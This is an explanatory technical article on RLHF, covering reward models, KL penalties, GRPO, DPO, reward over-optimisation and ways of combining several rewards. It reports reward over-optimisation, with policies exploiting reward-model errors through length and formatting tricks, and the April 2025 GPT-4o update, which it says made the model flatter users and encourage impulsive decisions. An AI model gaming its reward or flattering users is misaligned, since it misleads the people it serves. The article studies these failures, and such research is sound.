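# Extending RLHF to several objectives, changing objectives, and tasks no single person can judge

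## How RLHF works and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can define one. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train agents on Atari games from people's choices between clips of play. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI then applied it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method.

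RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it after instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the latter, a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code. RLHF covers what no program can check, such as whether advice is any good.

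### From a comparison to a reward model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who has kept a deposit. The model being trained is called the *policy*, written π. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible output y. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before RLHF, called the *reference policy* π_ref. The policy writes two answers. Answer A recommends sending a written demand with a deadline and then going to small-claims court. Answer B suggests calling the landlord again. An *evaluator* (any person or model whose judgment becomes feedback) picks A.

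To turn such choices into a score, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has some utility u to the evaluator, and that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_A - u_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sharpness β sets how random the evaluator's choices are. The evaluator picks the better answer about half the time when β is near zero and nearly always when β is large.

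The *reward model* is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y). With y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, it gives a probability of σ(0.8), or 0.69, that the evaluator picks A. The evaluator did pick A, so the loss is 0.37. Had the evaluator picked B, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have adjusted the scores more. β does not appear in this formula because the reward model learns utility already multiplied by β. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score does not change it.

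A comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so the only evidence of how strong a preference is comes from how often one answer beats another. Inferring strength this way can fail even with a single evaluator. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example in which one action is always worth 1 and another is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises the second action's value only 40% of the time and otherwise marks it as 0. The first action wins most comparisons, although the second has the higher average even on the evaluator's own marks.

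### The penalised objective and its solution

Next the policy changes so as to earn reward, at a price for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours outputs that the reference policy would rarely have produced. The coefficient η sets the price. (Most of the literature, Lambert included, writes β for this coefficient. Here η is always the KL coefficient and β always the sharpness of the evaluator's choices.)

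The problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\eta\big),$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective: for each prompt it becomes η log Z(x) − η KL(π‖π*), which is largest when π equals π*. So RLHF in its ideal form reweights the reference policy and never invents an output to which that policy gave zero probability.

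In the deposit example, suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. With the scores above and η = 0.5, the optimal policy answers A 68% of the time. At η = 0.1 it answers A more than 99.9% of the time, and at η = 5 only 33%, slightly more than the 30% before training.

In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible text, so training approaches the solution in small steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives the direction of each step. Training samples an output, computes r − η log(π/π_ref), and raises or lowers the output's probability in proportion to that value. The usual algorithm in early RLHF, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model. The value model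 predicts the expected reward, so that an output counts as good only if its reward beats the prediction.

**Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO)**, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G outputs, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. Each output then gets an *advantage*, which sets the size and direction of its update. In the notation of *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a later variant for mathematical reasoning with tools, it is

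$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one of eight answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If four of the eight succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. A group in which every answer scores the same provides no training signal. As in PPO, a clipping rule removes the incentive to push an output's probability much further from its value at sampling time. As Lambert discusses, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which almost all answers succeed or almost all fail. Some later variants omit the division, but they may learn less from hard prompts on which only one attempt succeeds.

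**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** drops the reward model instead. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the exact solution above and turns it round, so that the reward becomes a function of the policy: r(x, y) = η log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + η log Z(x). Only differences in reward enter the Bradley–Terry formula, and both answers share the same prompt, so the intractable Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

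$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \eta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. It uses a fixed set of comparisons, without reinforcement learning or sampling during training, which made it the standard choice for many open models in 2023 and 2024. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning still tends to win where developers have the resources for it, although he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify.

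### Reward over-optimisation

The learned reward r is an estimate of what people want, fitted to a finite set of comparisons, but all of this treats it as if it were exact. Optimisation therefore favours outputs that r scores too high. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called *reward over-optimisation*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way to measure this without paying people to label every stage of training. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. Its scores counted as the truth (the "gold" reward), and it labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against these learned rewards and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first, peaked and fell. Writing d for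 the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with a and b fitted to each reward model. The peak lies at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b and so a later peak, and more comparisons also helped, though below roughly 2,000 of them the reward models did little better than chance.

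Part of the loss is due to noise, since selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Noise alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the learned score, but it would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the comparison data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then keep making its answers longer.

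In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not prevent this. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a higher η only made the policy settle sooner, though this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. This suggests that the penalty limits how much the policy exploits a faulty reward model but does not correct the model. Collecting new comparisons addresses the faults directly. Under untested simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score.

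DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Its inventors had left open whether this would happen. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, with half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

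How far is it safe to go, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the number of comparisons, M. In their model the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of those answers is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL budget of K, the average gain over the reference policy cannot exceed

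$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

No method can choose well among answers it has no information about. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are usable for a given prompt, and the best of n normal draws lies about s√(2 log n) above the mean. The recommended budget therefore grows very slowly, like log(pM). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M and raises the ceiling by about 40%.

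They checked the growth in M over exactly that range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57% for a linear fit in M. Plain log M did almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The bound describes a plateau and does not cover the decline past the peak, which comes from errors in the particular reward model. The tests selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

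### What the basic method takes for granted

Over-optimisation occurred in these experiments even though the gold model was close to an ideal evaluator. It applied a single, unchanging standard and was correct by construction. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up does not cover a further gap, between the labels people give and what they actually want. Real evaluators introduce this gap, and RLHF in its basic form does not account for it because it assumes a single, fixed objective and a competent evaluator.

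Casper and colleagues listed failures of all three assumptions among the limitations of RLHF. Disagreement between people and the difficulty of judging hard tasks each have their own entry, labelled "fundamental", a term they reserve for problems that RLHF cannot fully solve from within. They mention changing preferences only briefly, in an entry on how hard it is to express one person's values as a reward function.

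Standard RLHF assumes a single objective. It fits one reward r(x, y) to all the comparisons, without recording who made each choice or why. But people can want different things from the same request. One tenant writing to a landlord wants the deposit back and doesn't mind a fight, while another needs a reference from the same landlord and would prefer a softer letter. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known projects, among annotators or between annotators and researchers. The standard model treats the remaining disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference wins. The obvious fix is to keep several rewards r₁, …, r_k and maximise a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k. Another is to maximise r₁ while requiring r₂ to reach some level c. The training signal is then r₁ + λ(r₂ − c), where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty for falling short. Someone still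 has to choose the weights in the first method and the level c in the second.

*A fixed objective.* The reward model also does not account for when each comparison was made. People new to chatbots may like having the whole deposit procedure explained. A year later, many of them want only the letter drafted, but the old comparisons still count in full, so the policy keeps explaining the procedure.

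RLHF assumes that evaluators are competent. The Bradley–Terry model allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer as the gap in quality widens and average out over many comparisons. But some mistakes are systematic. For example, an evaluator with no legal training might compare two drafts of a letter about a residential lease. She might prefer the draft that cites a statute by section number to the one that admits the rules vary by region, without knowing that the cited section governs commercial leases. Other lay evaluators are likely to make the same choice, so collecting more comparisons reinforces the error in the reward model, and no program can check the letter for it.

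## Adding several rewards together

The usual way to train on several objectives is to replace the single reward in RLHF with a weighted sum of rewards, w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k, and leave the rest unchanged. Combining several scores into one number is called *scalarisation*. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot's letters to landlords to be both firm and courteous, and trains one reward model for each quality. Weights of 0.7 for firmness and 0.3 for courtesy then seem to make firmness matter a little more than twice as much as courtesy.

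The weights reflect how much each objective matters only if the two rewards share a unit, and usually they don't. Learned scores spread more widely as the sharpness β of the evaluators' choices increases. If evaluators spot a rude letter at once but can hardly tell which of two letters is firmer, the courtesy scores will spread more widely than the firmness scores, whether or not courtesy matters more. Other rewards come in units of their own, such as the share of tests a program passes, a yes-or-no check on format, or a rubric score.

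### Rewards on different scales

Suppose the letters sampled for one prompt have firmness scores with a standard deviation of 4 and courtesy scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two scores are uncorrelated and weighted equally. A letter one standard deviation above average on firmness gains 4 points, while a letter one standard deviation above average on courtesy gains only 0.5, so firmness has eight times the influence. GRPO's normalisation does not correct this imbalance, because it happens after the scores are added. The total has a standard deviation of √(16 + 0.25), or about 4.03, so the two letters get advantages of about 0.99 and 0.12.

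*Two is better than one* (2026) derives the same rule, that adding rewards before normalising them down-weights the less variable reward by the ratio of the standard deviations. In its test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy peaked early and then drifted down with the rewards added first, but stayed at its peak with each reward normalised separately.

A weight of 8 on courtesy would restore the balance in the example, but only while the rewards' spreads stay the same. These spreads differ between prompts and change during training. *MO-GRPO* (2025) therefore proposed setting the weights automatically from each reward's variance, after finding that GRPO tended to optimise one objective to the detriment of the others.

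A high-variance reward also affects the size of the whole update. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four outputs and three rewards in which one reward supplies 91% of the variance of the total. Since GRPO divides by the square root of that variance, this one reward largely determines the size of the policy's step on the prompt. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations and leaves the weighted sum in the numerator unchanged.

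### Normalising each reward first

Researchers at NVIDIA moved the normalisation to before the addition. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, call the method group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation. For each output i in a group and each reward k, it computes a separate advantage, and then adds those:

$$A_i^{(k)} = \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mathrm{mean}(r^{(k)})}{\mathrm{std}(r^{(k)})}, \qquad S_i = \sum_k w_k A_i^{(k)}.$$

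A last step normalises S over the whole training batch so that updates do not grow as developers add rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

The main argument for GDPO is about lost information more than scale. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two sampled outputs per group. In one group, the first output fails both checks and the second passes one, so the totals are (0, 1). In another, the first fails both and the second passes both, so the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1.) GDPO gives ±0.71 for the first group, where only one reward varies, and twice that, ±1.41, for the second, where both vary.

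Liu and colleagues give a second example, but it does not work as they describe. Three outputs score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each output an advantage of zero and the group provides no training signal. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. It does for each reward separately, but the advantages for the second reward are the exact negatives of those for the first, so they cancel when added with equal weights. The same happens with any two equally weighted rewards when every output in the group has the same total.

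They compared the two methods on three tasks. In tool calling, where a model must choose a function and fill in its arguments, one reward covered correctness and the other covered format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting. They also tried GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which does distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 2). That version learned to call tools about as well as ordinary GRPO, but none of its outputs had the correct format.

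In the mathematics experiments, models were rewarded for a correct final answer and for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all fifteen combinations of three models and five benchmarks. Its accuracy was higher in ten of them, equal in one and lower in four. The paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is therefore true for length, but true for accuracy only in most cases.

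The coding results are similar. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's pass rate was 1 to 3 points higher on each of four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer over-long answers on all four.

Other tests found a smaller benefit from GDPO. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of coding model on seven rewards. GDPO's average score was 1.6 points higher than GRPO's for the largest model, and the two differed by at most 0.2 points for the other three. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of annotated training logs, records four variants of GDPO that all failed to beat a single combined reward. At least one of those runs ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against the method. The diagnosis that normalising five rewards to the same size made correctness only one signal among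 five is still plausible.

### What a weight can mean

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) describes a side effect of normalising each reward separately. On prompt x, GDPO in effect gives reward k the weight w_k/σ_k(x), where σ_k(x) is the spread of that reward on the prompt. Two letters with courtesy scores of 0.50 and 0.51 therefore get nearly the same advantages as two with scores of 0 and 1, even though the 0.01 difference may be pure noise. Yes-or-no rewards mostly avoid this problem. With four outputs, their spread can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.58.

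Correlation between rewards also changes their effective weights. When two normalised rewards have a correlation of ρ, their weighted sum has a covariance of w₁ + ρw₂ with the first and w₂ + ρw₁ with the second. With weights of 1.0 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, the covariances are 1.3 and 1.1. The developer intended a ratio of two to one but got one close to equal, because whatever the rewards have in common counts twice. In the tool-calling runs of Olaleye and colleagues, the overlap between rewards would have made up 34% of the variance of a plain normalised sum with two rewards and 57% with four. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) raises the related concern that a combined reward can leave performance very uneven across objectives when most of them resemble one another and a few conflict with the rest.

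Olaleye and colleagues point out that whether this is a distortion depends on what the developer meant. If the developer meant that one point of firmness is worth two points of courtesy, the raw weighted sum is correct. Correlation then needs no correction, and normalising each reward first departs from the stated preference. If the developer meant that courtesy should have half the influence on training, not counting what it shares with firmness, the developer has to remove the overlap.

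Their method removes it by making the advantages uncorrelated before adding them. With three or four rewards, it earned more reward in training than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but it was no more accurate on held-out tasks. With two rewards, it did worse than GDPO even in training. For two rewards with weights a > b, the method gives the second reward a negative weight when the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1.0 and 0.3. This happened in a mathematics experiment with two nearly identical rewards, where training pushed the format reward down from 0.67 to 0.13.

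*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects to all these methods because they sum the rewards before updating the policy. Conflicting objectives can therefore still pull the same update in opposite directions, however carefully one normalises the rewards.

### Easy rewards and hard ones

Rewards on the same scale can still differ in how easy they are to earn. A model can learn to shorten its answers much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 of 500 training steps, and correctness fell during that time.

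When an easy reward such as length dominates, the natural response is to lower its weight. An experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Going down to 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. The easy reward therefore does not dominate at every weight, but lowering the weight has little effect over much of its range and then a sudden one.

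GRPO's formula may be part of the reason. If every answer in a group is wrong, length is the only reward that varies. The total reward and its standard deviation are then both proportional to the length weight w, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A weight of 0.01 therefore gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. It is unclear how much this contributed, because the runs also used a sampling rule meant to discard groups that provide little training signal.

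What worked better was to pay the easy reward only once the hard one passes a threshold t:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With equal weights, a short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one. Under the conditioned reward, a short wrong answer earns nothing, a long correct one earns 1, and a short correct one earns 2. Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had the following results on AIME.

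| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the plain length reward, both methods left the model less accurate than it was before training. Only GDPO with the conditioned reward improved on the starting model, though one in eight of its answers ran long. Conditioning also made the effect of the weights more predictable, as lowering the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers. Based on its failed runs, *What Broke & Why* also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness instead of adding them separately. However, a reward that counts only when another one does is correlated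 with it by construction, so Olaleye and colleagues' analysis implies that its stated weight again understates or overstates its influence.

### Good on every count

A conditioned reward only prevents brevity from making up for a wrong answer. In a plain sum, any strength can make up for any weakness. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to transform the rewards so that their sum would represent being good on every count.

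They begin with a single reward and call an output good if an evaluator would prefer it to some reference answer with reward r_ref. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref). Suppose the aim of training is to make the policy produce what the reference policy would have produced, restricted to good outputs. More generally, let the aim be a policy proportional to π_ref · P(good)^{1/η}. The exact solution of the penalised objective is proportional to π_ref · exp(u/η), where u is whatever training maximises. The two match if u = log P(good), which gives

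$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

When an output is judged on several qualities, each quality has its own reward and reference level. If the judgments are independent given the output, the probability that the output is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so maximising this probability means maximising the sum of the transformed rewards.

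Their example can be applied to two letters to the landlord. Letter A beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both firmness and courtesy. Letter B beats it with probability 0.99 on courtesy but only 0.45 on firmness. Each letter's raw rewards add up to the same total, about 4.4, so training on the sum would favour neither. After the transformation, A has a 0.81 probability of being good on both counts, and B has a 0.45 probability. With η = 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.8.

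The transformation also flattens the reward for outputs that already score well. Raising an output's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its relative probability by ten under the raw reward, but by only 1.01 under the transformed one. A learned reward model can hardly distinguish two such outputs, so the raw reward trains the policy on differences that are mostly error. Below the reference level, the transformed reward is close to linear, and training concentrates on outputs that are still poor.

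Wang and colleagues tested the transformed sum on helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with many different KL penalties and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. An output counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. Close to the start, where over-optimisation has hardly begun, it probably did better because it favours outputs that are good on every count. Further out, the raw sum's results began to deteriorate and the gap became much larger. With a single reward, the transformed version also produced fewer of the tricks that raise reward scores, such as formatting answers as lists or telling the user to consult a professional.

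This result has two caveats. It defines success as being good on both qualities, which is the goal the transformation was derived to meet, and a developer who is happy to trade one quality for the other might prefer the raw sum. The developer also still has to choose how to balance the qualities, now largely through reference levels instead of weights. If the reference level for courtesy is low, courtesy is soon good enough and training shifts to firmness. The choice of reference levels matters a good deal. In tests on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid with one fixed reference level for all prompts did worse than the raw reward.

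### An experiment in which the function hardly mattered

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, found that the method of combining rewards made little measurable difference, whereas the results above suggest that developers should choose it with great care. He had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of answers on a dozen separate principles, including factuality, toxicity, sycophancy and conciseness, and trained a preference model for each. He then trained policies with PPO on seven combinations of the scores: a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, a lower quantile, the median and the geometric mean. Every combination beat the baseline, a single preference model trained on comparisons that followed more general principles sampled from Anthropic's "constitution". But when GPT-4-Turbo compared the seven policies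 with one another, the differences were indistinguishable from noise.

Several features of the experiment could explain this. The first is how much the principles agree. If one answer scores higher than another on all twelve principles, the minimum, median and weighted sum all rank it higher, so the choice of function matters only when principles conflict. Williams found that some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, whereas Wang and colleagues worked with two goals known to conflict, and Liu and colleagues with a length limit that cuts into the reasoning a model needs to answer correctly.

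His rewards were also produced in similar ways. One model labelled the same kind of comparisons for every principle, and the preference models shared a design, so the rewards were probably closer in scale and difficulty than a format check and a mathematics problem. He also used PPO, which avoided the problem that GRPO tends to erase differences between groups.

The seven-way comparison used GPT-2-medium, a small model even then, and recorded only which of two answers was better overall. A policy that gave up some factuality for more empathy could therefore score the same as one that did the reverse. Wang and colleagues scored each quality separately, which would show the difference.

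The choice of combining function probably matters more the more the rewards conflict and differ in scale. None of these studies tested this directly. Doing so would mean running Williams's seven functions on conflicting rewards and scoring each objective separately.

When he fitted the weights of the weighted sum to human preference data, the sycophancy principle was the only one to get a negative weight, because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answer. Keeping the rewards separate lets a developer see this preference, which a single reward would hide, and set that weight to zero.

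### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which had some 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals, and that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the result. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

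OpenAI says that signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI believes the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

This can happen even if nobody lowers a weight. Suppose training uses one normalised reward, and developers add a second with the same weight and spread. If the two are unrelated, the correlation between the total and the original reward falls from 1 to 0.71. If they conflict, with a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.5. OpenAI has not published its weights or said how it combines its signals, so outsiders cannot tell whether this is what went wrong. OpenAI calls its own explanation an early assessment.

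The tests before release did not catch the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user data was positive. That data included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward had come from, so a model that had learned to please raters would be expected to pass.

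OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it added that it would make sycophancy evaluations part of the release process, and that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when user trials looked good.

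## Setting the trade-off between objectives

A developer who trains on a weighted sum of objectives has to choose the weights before seeing what balance of qualities they produce. It is often easier to start by comparing outcomes. If one policy is at least as good as another on every objective and better on at least one, it *dominates* the other, and there is no reason to use the dominated policy. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*. Moving along the front means doing worse on one objective to do better on another, so someone has to choose a point on it.

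### Do weighted sums miss part of the front?

Papers on this subject often say that weighted sums miss solutions where the Pareto front is not convex. For example, *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states that they often fail to find such solutions. Whether this matters for RLHF depends on whether the front consists of single answers or of policies.

Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt, scored for helpfulness and safety: A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.5, 0.5) and C (0.2, 0.9). None dominates another, so all three are on the front of single answers. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, A scores 0.2 + 0.7w, C scores 0.9 − 0.7w, and B always scores 0.5. A beats B whenever w is above 3/7, and C beats B whenever w is below 4/7. Every w falls in at least one of these ranges, so no weighting makes B the best answer.

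But a policy that chooses at random between A and C, with equal probability, averages 0.55 on both objectives, which is better than B on both. Since RLHF maximises averages, a policy that always answers B is not on the front. More generally, choosing at random between two policies gives averages on the line between theirs, so the averages that policies can reach form a convex set. Every point on the front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum of the objectives.

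The weighted sum does not reward balance within a single answer. Half the users get a useful but reckless answer, the other half get a safe but nearly useless one, and nobody gets the balanced answer, B. A developer who wants balanced answers has to change how each answer is scored before averaging. For instance, multiplying the two scores gives 0.25 for B and only 0.18 for A and C. The transformed rewards of Wang and colleagues have this effect when the scores are probabilities of being good.

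Without the KL penalty, A and C tie at w = 0.5, as does every mixture of them, and the slightest change in w moves the best policy entirely to one of the two. With the penalty, each set of weights has exactly one optimal policy, which changes smoothly with the weights. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, η is 0.1, and training maximises helpfulness plus λ times safety. At λ = 1, the optimal policy gives A and C 42% each and B 16%, and averages 0.54 on both objectives. In this example, training makes B less likely whatever the weights.

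A smooth change can still be a very uneven one:

| Weight λ on safety | Average safety of the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 1.1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.90 |

In practice, it is hard to choose weights that produce the intended trade-off, because halving or doubling a weight may have almost no effect in one range and a very large effect in another. The length weights in the GDPO experiments behaved much like this.

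Two toy experiments that researchers offer as evidence against weighted sums are consistent with this. In the first, by He and colleagues, a simulated fisherman chose between fishing and gathering wood, and the policies trained on weighted sums tended to pursue one at the expense of the other. This is expected if an hour of fishing always reduces the wood gathered by the same amount, since the weighted sum is then highest at an extreme for all weights but one. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used prompts and answers that were numbers between 0 and 1, with two pairs of reward formulas. DPO on a weighted mixture missed much of the front. For the first pair, however, both rewards are concave in the answer, so varying the weight would trace every trade-off for a given prompt. Only the second pair resembles the A, B and C example, because both rewards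 are convex in the answer and a weighted sum is always highest at an answer of 0 or 1.

### Limits instead of weights

A developer can set a limit on harm and train the model to be as helpful as possible within it, instead of looking for a weight that produces the desired outcome. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) presents a training method based on this idea.

Crowdworkers first label each answer, marking it safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank two answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter threatening to publish the landlord's home address. The worker can rank a well-written threat as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless, without having to decide which matters more.

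The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model r. The harmlessness rankings train a *cost model* c, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. A limit on c requires a zero point, which comparisons cannot supply because they fix only the differences between scores. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safe-or-harmful labels to the loss. With y_h for the more harmful answer of a pair, y_s for the less harmful one, and s equal to +1 for answers labelled harmful and −1 for those labelled safe, it is

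$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\log\sigma\big(c(y_h)-c(y_s)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h\,c(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_s\,c(y_s)\big).$$

The last two terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it.

Ideally every answer would then satisfy c ≤ 0. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c] + d \le 0,$$

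where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The policy trains on r − λc, and λ changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, gives an explicit rule:

$$\log\lambda_{\text{new}} = \log\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J_c,$$

where J_c is the estimated amount by which average cost exceeds the limit and α is a step size. With λ = 1, α = 0.1 and an excess of 0.5, λ rises to about 1.05. It keeps rising while the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy is inside it. The method also divides the training signal by 1 + λ, so that a large λ shifts the balance between the objectives without making the whole update larger.

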